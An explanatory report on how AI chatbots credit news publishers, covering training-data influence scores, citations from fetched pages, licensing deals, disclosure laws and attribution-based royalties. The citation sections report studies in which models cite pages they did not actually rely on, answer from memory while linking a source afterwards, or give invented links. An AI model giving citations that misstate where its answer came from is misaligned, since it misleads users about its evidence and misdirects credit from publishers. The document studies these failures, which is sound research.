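Suppose a developer reports that the Chronicle's story had the highest influence score for the answer about the bridge. This is a good reason to read the story. If it contains the date and few other documents do, the model probably learned the date partly from it. If the story names the bridge but gives no date, the score might reflect a real but indirect effect or just noise. A low score is weak evidence that the story didn't matter, and even weaker if many newspapers reported the closure.

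As with dataset inference, the average score for a whole archive can be more informative than one article's score, because random errors partly cancel. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, sentences with the property usually had higher average scores than other sentences, even when the top-ten lists were poor. Ruis and colleagues also found patterns for whole sources. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as expected among the most influential documents for math problems.

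However, StackExchange pages were also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely. A publisher would need to know whether its archive made answers more or less likely, as well as by how much. Averaging also can't remove an error that affects most articles in the same way. News stories often begin with a place and a date, much like the fragment about Buenos Aires, so the scoring method that favored such fragments might overrate a news archive. The developer could check for this by scoring an archive that the model had never trained on, with articles of similar subjects, dates and lengths.

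An archive also makes a direct test more practical. The developer could train a few smaller models with the archive and a few without it, then compare their answers. This would take perhaps ten training runs instead of one for every article. The test would measure what the archive added to the rest of the corpus, so facts that other newspapers also reported would have little effect on the result.

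An influence score for an article or an archive can't determine how much credit its publisher deserves. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in using attribution to assign credit. If a blog copied the Chronicle's story and only the blog's copy was in the training data, even a perfectly accurate method would credit the blog.

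## Citations from pages fetched while answering

The links in ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products lead to pages that the system retrieved while answering. The system can credit a newspaper this way even if the model never trained on its stories, but it can't credit a story that the model learned in training unless it also fetches that story.

### From question to link

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot when the Mill Street bridge closed. Google's documentation for Gemini and OpenAI's for its own models describe roughly the same steps:

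1. The model decides whether a search would help. If it decides not to search, it answers from its weights and has no page to link to.
2. The model writes one or more search queries, such as "Mill Street bridge closure date".
3. A search engine looks up the queries in its index, a catalogue of pages it has already collected, and returns results with titles and addresses.
4. The system adds text from the results to the model's input. Some models can also open a page, search within it, or send a new query.
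5. The model writes the answer, and the system returns it with a list of links. Each entry gives a page's address and the part of the answer it belongs to.

In Google's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One entry links the first of the answer's two sentences (characters 0 to 56), about Spain beating England, to a page on Al Jazeera's site. Another links the second sentence, about Spain's record number of titles, to a page on UEFA's site.

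The queries can differ a lot from the user's question. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher asking about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user never mentioned CHS-114, but the second query helps determine which publishers could receive a link.

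A search result includes the page's address, so the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights. Relying on that recall is how models without search come to invent references. But the model still chooses which pages to use and cite. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites, so an answer can draw on a page without linking to it.

### Training without fetching, and fetching without training

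OpenAI lets publishers set crawler permissions for search and training separately, so the Chronicle could let its stories appear in ChatGPT's search results while asking OpenAI not to train on them. The Chronicle could also license its archive for training and block the search crawler. The model might then learn the date of the bridge closure, but the system would have no Chronicle page to link to, and would link to a blog instead if it found the date there.

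Retrieval works well for news that is too recent to be in the training data. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories. They asked the questions in February 2026, after every model's training data ended and usually within a day of the story's publication. On questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the chatbots scored between 89% and 97% with search and between 51% and 61% without it. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models could presumably answer some questions from training data about the people and places involved.

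In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) turned search off and asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories from before a model's training data ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of the event. Of those answers, 92% gave no source, not even a phrase like "Canadian media".

The researchers didn't ask for sources, so the 92% describes what models do by default. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a model had learned about an event from a newspaper, a wire service or Wikipedia. Most mentions of news outlets came when the models couldn't answer. CBC News, the outlet they mentioned most, appeared 238 times as the source of a claim and 1,972 times as a place to look for more information.

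### Two ways a citation can fail

Suppose the chatbot does search, correctly answers "May 4", and links to a page on the Chronicle's site. The link could still be wrong in two ways. The page might not support the answer, for example if it describes the bridge's history but not the closure. Or the page might give the date, but the model might have answered from its weights and added the link afterward.

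A reader can discover an unsupported claim by opening the cited page. Such claims are common in some fields. Suzgun and colleagues cite research on medical answers in which sources may not have adequately supported 30 to 50% of individual statements.

The second problem is that a model may cite a page that supports its answer without having taken the answer from that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have read this in the document, or it may have already known it and looked for a document that agreed. A reader can't tell which by opening the document, because the answer and the citation would be the same in both cases.

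Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A faithful citation is therefore both corroborative and contributive. But the document contributed because the model read it while answering, so the citation gives no evidence about what the model learned in training.

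### Measuring post-rationalization

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to answer questions from retrieved documents. They copied a few words from one of its answers, added them to another document, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document, it had probably chosen its citation by matching words.

When the words were added to a relevant document that the model hadn't cited before, the model cited it in 57% of the new answers that repeated the original wording. When they were added to an unrelated document, the model cited that document in 12% of such answers.

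Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They measured how often the model would cite the same passage without the added words, and subtracted that from the result:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words added})$$

The control matters because the model may have cited a passage for reasons other than the added words. In one version of the test, the researchers added words to passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited these passages 100% of the time without the added words, and it cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90% of the time with them. Without the control, the 79 to 90% rate would look like severe post-rationalization.

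They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, giving it five passages per question and requiring one citation for each sentence. In the main version, they used passages the model had not cited for the sentence in question. Removing the added words restored the original input, so the control rate was zero. The added words moved 9.1% to 14.8% of the citations on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on a fourth set with passages from the web.

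In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave a nearly identical answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

Some of the gap between 57% and the newer results probably comes from the different models and instructions. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document to its existing citations. Qwen had to drop the original document to cite the altered one.

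Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the Qwen model that other researchers had trained to search for information, with rewards for correct answers. None was detectably less prone to post-rationalization than the original, and one was slightly worse on the web passages. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and the models had to use five supplied passages instead of searching.

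These tests show that a few matching words can move a citation, but they don't prove that the answer came from the weights. The model could have read the article on Ledger, used it, and then picked the wrong passage to cite. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model was arguably following its instructions, since the altered passage did contain words from the answer.

A more direct test would be to change the date itself on the Chronicle's page, from May 4 to May 9. A model that relied on the page should then answer "May 9". If it still answered "May 4" and cited the page, the date must have come from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues propose a condition like this for faithful citations, but their experiment didn't test it.

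Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors and found that in 8.2% of them, the model had relied on its own knowledge or reasoning instead of what it had retrieved. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%. But they could only count cases that led to a wrong answer. If a model ignores a page and still answers correctly, the result looks like any other correct answer.

Post-rationalization is probably less common for breaking news, because the model can't have learned about events that happened after it was trained. It is more likely for older facts that the model learned well in training, which are also the facts a newspaper might have sold a license to train on. The model may then cite a newspaper whose page it didn't need, even if it originally learned the fact from another publisher.

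### Tests on news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 study from the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school, reported a test of eight AI search tools. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, although an ordinary Google search for each excerpt found the original article within the first three results.

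Some of the tools also invented addresses. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 responses.

Licensing deals didn't guarantee correct citations either. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from that newspaper and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. Time, which had deals with both companies, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, but Time's chief operating officer said neither company had promised complete accuracy.

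The Tow Center ran each query once, and most readers don't ask a chatbot to identify a quotation. The tools it tested are also out of date. By February 2026, four of the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered more than 90% of their news questions correctly. That result isn't directly comparable with the Tow Center's, because choosing from five options is easier than identifying an article. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

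Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots to cite their sources, and all six gave links in at least 84% of responses. But the chatbots that cited most often weren't reliably the most accurate. GPT-5 gave links in 97.8% of responses and answered 85.0% of questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and answered 93.7% correctly.

The links also usually didn't go to the BBC, although every question came from a BBC story. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of responses, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so a company that respects those restrictions will cite it less. The chatbots could still find many of the same facts on other sites, and a link to one of those sites may fully support the answer without crediting the BBC for its reporting.

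More than 70% of the errors happened because the search missed the relevant information or found a source with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources gave 10 to 12%, and models used those figures instead. In such a case, the cited page supports the model's answer, but the answer doesn't match the story in the question.

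### What the Canadian audit found with search on

In the second part of their audit, Bridgman and Owen turned search on and asked four models, each one of its company's cheaper models, about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. The articles were too recent to be in the models' training data. The researchers varied how much each question revealed about the source. When they asked about the topic in general terms without requesting sources, the models named the outlet that had published the article in 1 to 16% of responses. About half of the responses linked to some Canadian news site.

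The naming rates rose to between 74% and 97% when the researchers named the outlet in the question and added "Please cite your sources." The table compares these questions with the general ones.

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site, general question | Linked to a Canadian news site, outlet named and sources requested | Named the outlet, outlet named and sources requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
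| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that better attribution is technically possible and that companies choose not to provide it by default. The results for ChatGPT and Grok support this, since both gave about twice as many links when the question named the outlet and requested sources. The high naming rates are weaker evidence, because a model asked about the Toronto Star's reporting on canceled condo projects can name the Toronto Star by repeating the question. Claude and Gemini named the outlet far more often when the question named it and requested sources, but they didn't link to Canadian news sites any more often.

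Links to any of 76 Canadian news domains also counted, even if the article came from a different outlet. In a small check of the consumer version of Claude, the researchers asked about a story from the Toronto Star, which has a paywall. Claude found facts from the Star's reporting on the Cloverdale Mall but credited Toronto Life, a free publication that had also covered them.

The results with search on can't be compared directly with the 92% from the first part of the audit. In the first part, the researchers asked about major stories that the models could have learned in training, and counted whether an answer gave any source. In the second, they asked about individual recent articles and checked whether the model named the outlet that published each one. Both parts show that models seldom name a newspaper in the text of an answer unless asked, but the system could also supply a link from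 a page it had fetched only when search was on.

### Whether licensed publishers get more links

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT cites publishers more often if they have a deal with OpenAI. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) analyzed 129.3 million citations from seven AI search products in June 2026. Among news pages with at least one citation, those from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations on ChatGPT, 48% more than the 6.9 average for publishers without any AI deal. Publishers licensed by Google or Perplexity had no such advantage in the licensing company's own products.

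Both companies behind the study sell services to people who want publicity. They describe the result as an association rather than proof of cause. AI companies tend to sign deals with large, well-known publishers, which search engines may favor anyway. On Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, publishers licensed by other companies (OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity) all earned at least 61% more citations per page than unlicensed ones.

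Prominence may not explain the whole difference. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI earned 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but only 45% more on average on the other platforms. If the 45% reflects their general popularity, they earned about 46% more citations per page on ChatGPT than popularity would predict ($2.12/1.45 \approx 1.46$). The deals could have caused this, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT search uses content supplied directly by partners. But ChatGPT might also be more likely to cite the kinds of pages these publishers produce, with or without a deal. Comparing citations before and after each publisher signed would better test whether the deals had an effect.

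BuzzStream, another company that sells publicity tools, is more skeptical in *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*. In its sample, OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also made up seven of the ten most-cited news sites across all the products it studied. The Associated Press had agreed to supply Google with a news feed for Gemini, yet it didn't appear in any of the Gemini results. BuzzStream points out that links usually come from live search, so there is little reason to expect a training data deal to increase them.

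Both studies counted links without checking whether the pages supported the answers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger also found that dated news articles received 5.1% of the citations that went to licensed publishers, while product reviews, buying guides and "best of" lists received 58.8%. Even if an OpenAI deal increases a publisher's citations, most of the added citations may go to pages unlike the Chronicle's story about the bridge.

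## What licensing contracts promise and what can be delivered

Publishers and AI companies keep most of their licensing contracts confidential, so outsiders know the terms mainly from announcements, financial results and reporters' sources. A contract may cover training even if the announcement doesn't mention it. When AI companies have publicly promised to credit a publisher, they have usually meant credit in search answers.

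### Archives and links

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, signed an early deal with OpenAI in July 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023) quotes their joint statement, which said OpenAI was "licensing part of AP's text archive" and AP would get the use of OpenAI's technology and expertise. According to MediaPost's *Associated Press and OpenAI Collaborate On Generative AI*, AP's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, was pleased that OpenAI respected "the value of our intellectual property". Fortune reported in December 2023 that the deal had no provisions for what ChatGPT generates. AP had licensed text for training, but the announced terms did not require ChatGPT to name AP.

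The German publisher Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, got more from OpenAI five months later. In OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), the companies promised that ChatGPT's answers would include "attribution and links to the full articles". They announced the use of Axel Springer's content for training in a separate paragraph, which doesn't mention credit. ChatGPT can therefore link to a Politico story it fetches, but the announcement gives Politico no claim to a mention when ChatGPT answers without searching, using facts it learned from the story in training.

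The Financial Times announced a similar agreement in April 2024, with attributed summaries, quotes and links. When the Washington Post joined in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised "clear attribution and direct links to full articles" and did not mention training. The Guardian's February 2025 announcement had similar wording, according to Digiday's *What The Washington Post’s deal with OpenAI says about the future*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Digiday that the company uses a direct feed of its partners' content to display summaries, quotes and links. The spokesperson also said that "post training", which probably means further training after pretraining, makes answers about a publisher's content more accurate. The newer deals may therefore still involve some training.

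A feed makes the promised links technically easy to provide, but the system still has to find the right article and cite it. ChatGPT failed to do this for some partners in the Tow Center's tests.

OpenAI made the same distinction in its failed talks with the New York Times. After the newspaper sued, OpenAI wrote in a post that the negotiations had focused on "real-time display with attribution in ChatGPT". It also argued there that no single source, including the Times, is significant for what a model is meant to learn. A company that believes this has little reason to pay for tracing what a model learned back to a newspaper. The argument is reasonable for grammar and widely reported facts, but weaker for an exclusive, because one newspaper may be the model's only source on the event.

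### Informa's citation clause

One agreement that appears to cover training does mention citation. In May 2024, Informa, the British owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal giving Microsoft access to some of its content. Informa's statement, reproduced in DirectorsTalk's *Informa PLC delivering growth and momentum, strong operating performance*, lists limits on verbatim extracts and "alignment on the importance of detailed citation references" among the contract's protections. Taylor & Francis also told Times Higher Education that the importance of detailed citation was fundamental to the agreement.

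The wording is weaker than a promise to cite, because two companies can agree that citations are important without deciding which product must provide them, how often, or what happens if they are wrong. The contract may be more specific, but this phrase is all Informa published about citations. Informa also announced an initial fee of more than $10 million and further payments in 2025, 2026 and 2027, but did not tie them to citations.

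Informa also described four areas of work, and citation and data access are separate items:

- Microsoft gets non-exclusive access to content "to help improve relevance and performance of AI systems".
- The companies work together on a "Citation Engine" to make automated citation referencing faster and more accurate.
- They explore expert agents that would help authors, librarians and other customers with research.
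- Informa explores using Microsoft's AI in its own operations.

Informa's description of the "Citation Engine" fits both a tool that makes Microsoft's answers cite Taylor & Francis books and software that formats and checks references in manuscripts. A publisher would find the reference software useful even if no chatbot ever cited its books.

Suppose a student asks a Microsoft chatbot why concrete bridge decks crack, and the model learned part of the answer from a Taylor & Francis textbook. If the chatbot searches a licensed copy of the book, it can give the author, title and page. Searching the text is the only reliable way to produce a detailed reference, and it requires permission to use the book while the chatbot is answering. An expert agent for librarians would probably work this way.

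Without retrieval, Microsoft would have to rely on much weaker methods. Even the best models that Huang and colleagues trained to cite titles named the wrong document in about three in five citations to scientific papers. A search of the training corpus would mainly find copied passages, which the contract limits, and a high influence score wouldn't show that the book supports the answer. To comply with a strict reading of the clause, Microsoft would have to add retrieval to whatever training it does.

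### Limits on copying

A limit on verbatim output is easier to define than a duty to cite. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins asked authors to let it license their nonfiction for AI training. HarperCollins didn't name the AI company, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* says the agreement limits output to 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5% of a book's text. The AI company also agreed not to scrape pirate sites.

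For a book of 80,000 words, the 5% limit allows 4,000 words, or twenty passages of 200 words. A program can enforce the 200-word limit by comparing each answer with the book and stopping it before the 201st matching word. The 5% limit is harder to enforce if it applies to more than one answer, because 400 answers of 200 words each could contain the whole book without any one of them breaking either limit. The company would have to keep a running total across conversations and decide whether to count passages requested by different users together.

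A filter that looks only for exact matches can also miss copies with small changes. If a model alters one word in every 150, it never produces 200 consecutive words from the book, although a reader would recognize the text as a copy. A filter that also looks for near matches would catch this, but it might block some legitimate quotations.

The filter could also help with attribution. To detect a passage from a HarperCollins book, it needs an index of the licensed books, which can also record their titles. When an answer contains 60 words from one of these books, the filter could leave the quotation in place and add the title, much as GitHub's Copilot can show the file that matches its code. Like other searches for exact wording, this would miss paraphrases. But a contract could require such notices without depending on new research, since the developer already needs the index to enforce the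 copying limit.

### What happens when a license ends

The HarperCollins deal lasts three years. Publishers Weekly reported that Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, questioned what the end date would mean, since a model can't be untrained.

A license's end date has a clear effect on text stored outside the model's weights. The developer can delete its copies of the books, remove them from any search index and leave them out of future training runs. A newspaper that ends a display license can expect its pages to disappear from the licensed feed, although a chatbot may still find copies on other sites.

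The weights of the model trained during those three years already reflect the book. A contract could let the developer keep using that model, or require the developer to replace it with one trained without the book. Replacing models would be very expensive for a developer with thousands of licensors whose contracts end on different dates. Designs that keep each owner's text or weights separate would solve this, but researchers have tried them only on models much smaller than the leading chatbots. A licensor should probably treat a training fee as payment for permanent use in any model trained before the end date, unless the contract requires the developer to retire those models.

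### The market in late 2026

*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) covers content licensing deals logged by Rob Kelly, who runs the publication Media & the Machine. By his count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and roughly 40 to 50% now emphasize it. A deal can include training without emphasizing it, so the share of deals that include training may have fallen less than it appears.

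The wording of announcements has changed in the same direction. The lawyer Aaron Rubin told Digiday that AI companies facing copyright suits may avoid paying for training because it could look like "an implicit admission" that they should have paid before. If so, some deals may leave training out for legal reasons, regardless of what the developer does with text it already has.

Training rights are still for sale. Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026) offers organizations a collective license to train AI systems on content they buy or subscribe to, with royalties going to the rights holders. Kelly himself doesn't think developers are finished with training data.

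AP's newest reported deal is almost the reverse of its first. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) says that Anthropic signed a license with AP shortly before the American midterm elections. On election night, November 3, people who asked Claude for the latest polling data got answers credited to AP. That night's data was too new for training, so Claude must have received it while answering. Ehsan relayed an Adweek report based on two unnamed sources, and neither company confirmed the deal. The report didn't mention AP's archive.

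Meta's agreements are harder to classify. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Meta signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today to "incorporate" their content into its Llama model, which could mean training, retrieval or both. News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, followed with a three-year deal worth up to $50 million a year. Davies, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in November 2026 that Condé Nast had also signed.

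The publishers have disclosed little about these terms. Jon Roberts of People Inc., a magazine publisher among the first seven, described its agreement as flat, "all-you-can-eat" access. Meta can pay a flat fee without knowing which magazine contributed to an answer.

Large deals are becoming harder to get. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports a publishing executive as saying that talks with AI companies have nearly stopped. Some companies are still signing, though. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a roundup published on November 2, listed new Google deals with CNN and the British newspaper group Reach. The Brazilian newspaper Folha had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, while USA Today's owner had just sued OpenAI.

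### Payment by use and credit

Pachal describes a move toward metered payment, in which a publisher earns money when a system uses its content. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, at first let publishers charge AI crawlers for each visit. In July 2026 it switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer.

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), formerly the RSL Collective, applies a similar idea to many publishers at once. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ILC launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, and that its first customer was Yahoo's AI search product, Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue.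 The ILC divides the money among publishers according to how Scout used their content.

Under the rules, payment depends on how much content an AI product uses and whether it names the publisher, according to a passage of Guaglione's article that Deck (2026) quoted for Nieman Lab. A publisher might earn less when a product uses its page to check a fact than AP would when a product displays its detailed election results and credits it.

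For example, suppose the rules gave one share for a silent fact check and three for a credited display (these weights are invented). If Scout displayed and credited the Chronicle's stories 100 times and used a blog's pages for 100 fact checks, the Chronicle would get 300 of the 400 shares, or 75% of the money. If the two sources swapped roles, their payments would swap too. So if Scout credited the blog for a Chronicle story, the Chronicle would lose money as well as recognition.

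Counting pages that influence an answer without being cited also matters. Pachal cites research by AirOps, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its final answers. The other pages may have shaped the answer too, for instance by leading the model to reject a claim. Yahoo can log which pages Scout fetched and displayed, but it is harder to measure how much an uncited page affected the answer. To check their shares, publishers would need access to Yahoo's logs or an auditor with that access.

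RSL Collective's *Collective License* also describes royalties for training, due "whenever an AI application uses your content to generate a result". For a search product, someone can check this condition by looking at what the system fetched. For a trained model, the condition has no clear meaning, because all the training text helped shape the weights. One could argue that every answer uses every licensed article, or that no answer uses any one article enough to identify it. A training license with this condition would need an agreed way to estimate each article's contribution, and current estimates are unreliable for single articles.

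### What disclosure laws add

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For models released earlier, companies have until August 2027. The European Commission, which wrote the template for the summaries, gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026.

In the template, a developer has to name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10%. For licensed content, the developer has to disclose whether it signed licenses with rights holders and what kinds of content they covered, such as text or images, but needn't name the publishers. The Chronicle's domain could therefore appear in the summary if a developer scraped enough of the site, while an archive delivered under license could go unnamed.

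California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether any of the data is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. In practice, the summaries can be very general, as OpenAI's is.

Both laws concern the corpus as a whole. A publisher that finds its domain on a European list has good reason to ask for a license, or to run a statistical test on its archive. But neither law requires a developer to record what happened to each article or to explain where a model's answer came from.

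### Which promises a developer can keep

A contract can require more than these laws do. For example, it could require the developer to log each article's path through extraction, filtering and deduplication. Existing licensing standards cover only part of this. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, submitted as evidence to a House of Lords committee, describes a format for machine-readable license terms that lets AI systems record permissions and licensing events. By the collective's own comparison, the standard can't verify where content came from. If a blog copied the bridge story and attached its own license terms, the developer could have a valid record of permission from the blog but none from the original publisher.

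The table compares six possible promises with the mechanisms described earlier.

| Promise | Mechanism it needs | Available at production scale? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion records | Logs that follow each article into the final training set | Yes, if the developer keeps them | An auditor with access to the logs and the corpus |
| Links in search answers | Retrieval, with each page's address attached | Yes | Readers can check single answers; only the company can see all of them |
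| Output limits | A filter that compares answers with the licensed text | Yes for exact matches | The publisher can sample answers; an auditor could test the filter |
| Deletion | Erasing files and search entries; retraining to remove the text's effect on the weights | Yes for files; retraining is possible but very expensive | An auditor can check files and training logs; outside tests of the weights are weak for single articles |
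| Naming the source of trained knowledge | Labels in the training text and practice at citing them | No; the main tests used models with up to 14 billion weights | Readers can check whether the source supports the answer; showing cause requires retraining |
| Influence reports | Influence scores for the whole corpus | No; the largest search described here covered 160 billion tokens | Someone with the model, the corpus and enough computing power to retrain |

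A publisher can't check most of these promises alone. It could click links and try to get a chatbot to reproduce its articles, but it would need the developer's cooperation for the rest. An audit clause may therefore be more useful than a strongly worded promise of attribution. If a contract required ingestion records and let an independent auditor look up 500 randomly chosen articles, the publisher could at least estimate how much of its archive the developer had used.

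### Why publishers sign anyway

The simplest reason for a newspaper to license its archive is money. It has already paid for the archive, so a license brings in revenue at little extra cost. Kelly, who once ran a licensing business, calls this income "gravy, highly profitable". News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. Kelly argues that this could be more profit than most of News Corp's publications earn.

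A flat fee also suits a product whose contribution nobody can measure. If the Chronicle demanded payment for each answer that drew on its archive, it would have to argue over every estimate of how much the archive contributed. With a fixed price, it gets paid even if the model learns nothing from its stories. But the price may turn out to be too low. Gottlieb doubted that $2,500, the author's half of the $5,000 HarperCollins fee, was enough for a deal with so many unknowns.

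Refusing a license doesn't necessarily keep an archive out of a model, either. The Authors Guild supports fair licenses partly because they replace uncontrolled use with terms that authors can refuse or negotiate, such as limits on copying. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly that the aim is to bring AI use under licensing before it is established as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The guild, which was suing OpenAI at the time, noted that the HarperCollins offer wouldn't affect what authors could recover in such lawsuits, so an author could accept payment for future training without giving up a claim over past copying.

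For publishers that are losing readers to AI answers, links are a further reason to sign. Google's share of People Inc.'s traffic fell from 54% to 24% in two years, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*. People Inc. blamed Google's AI summaries, and has since blocked most AI crawlers and joined a Microsoft marketplace that pays for each use. It was large enough to negotiate, but a midsize newspaper like the Chronicle may not get an offer of its own. A collective license could therefore be the Chronicle's best chance of payment, though it would get credit only when a search product fetches and names its stories.

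## Paying rights holders according to attribution scores

Under a collective license like the ILC's, the Chronicle would earn money when a search product uses its stories, but not when a model answers from what it learned in training. Some researchers and music rights societies want developers to pay for that too. Under their proposals, a program scores the training works for their influence on each output, and the developer splits a fee among the rights holders of the highest-scoring works.

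*Computational Copyright* (2023), a royalty proposal for AI-generated music, pays the $k$ highest-scoring training examples equally. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, apply this rule to text. For each of $T$ tokens in an output, the scorer ranks all the training examples and takes the top $k$. If $D_A$ is the set of examples that belong to rights holder $A$, then $A$ receives this share of the fee:

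$$C_A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{|\text{TopK}_j \cap D_A|}{k}$$

Suppose a chatbot answers "May 4" to the question about the bridge, and $k$ is 4. For "May", one of the top four passages is from the Chronicle and three are from a public-domain almanac. For "4", three are from the Chronicle and one is from a blog. The Chronicle's share is $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{4})$, or 50%, and the blog's is 12.5%. If the developer sets aside one cent for the answer, the Chronicle earns half a cent. Nobody holds rights to the almanac, so the developer keeps the remaining 37.5%.

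The rule pays the four highest-scoring passages the same amount and the fifth nothing, however close their scores are. If forty newspapers reported the closure and their stories had nearly equal scores, small scoring errors could decide which four were paid.

### The case for paying by attribution

Wührl and colleagues argue that people will contribute less new work if AI companies profit from it and the contributors don't. A blanket license might satisfy writers who mainly want money, but writers who want to build a reputation need the product to name them.

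They imagine a creative-writing assistant that does both. Writers would receive a license fee whenever a developer trained on their work. If the assistant then suggested something very similar to a rare element of a writer's work, such as an unusual plot, the user would see the source and the writer would earn a tiny payment, or somewhat more if the user kept the suggestion. The service would cost more, but its users could avoid accidental plagiarism.

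This design doesn't require measuring influence, because the second payment depends on similarity. But a writer could earn money from a suggestion that the model learned from another source. When several works match, Wührl and colleagues would credit the oldest, since otherwise people could earn money by copying. That rule would favor the Chronicle over a blog that reprinted its story, as long as the dates were reliable.

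There is also an economic argument. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that flat licensing fees ignore differences in how much each work contributes and don't grow with the revenue from a model's outputs.

### STIM and SOCAN

Payment by attribution has gone furthest in music, probably because collecting societies already divide pooled income among many thousands of songwriters. In September 2025, the Swedish society STIM announced a license for AI music companies. Desmarais (2025) reports that the first licensee, the Stockholm startup Songfox, would use technology from a company called Sureel to trace its outputs to human-made works.

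STIM's *License for AI services* requires licensees to use an attribution provider that STIM approves. The provider must determine which recordings and compositions influenced the generated music, and to what extent. A company that retrains its model needs a new license.

STIM splits payments for training equally among all the works in the license, and it plans to divide payments for generated music according to attribution. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM will instead use information about how the works were used in training. It calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and is initially collecting monthly reports from licensees, partly to evaluate the technology.

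The launch statement, reproduced in CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, was much more confident. It promised "neutral, third-party attribution technology" that could trace each output to the works that influenced it. But the pilot is small, with "only a limited number of works", according to STIM as quoted by RouteNote. An early account of the license, *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, found no examples of actual payments.

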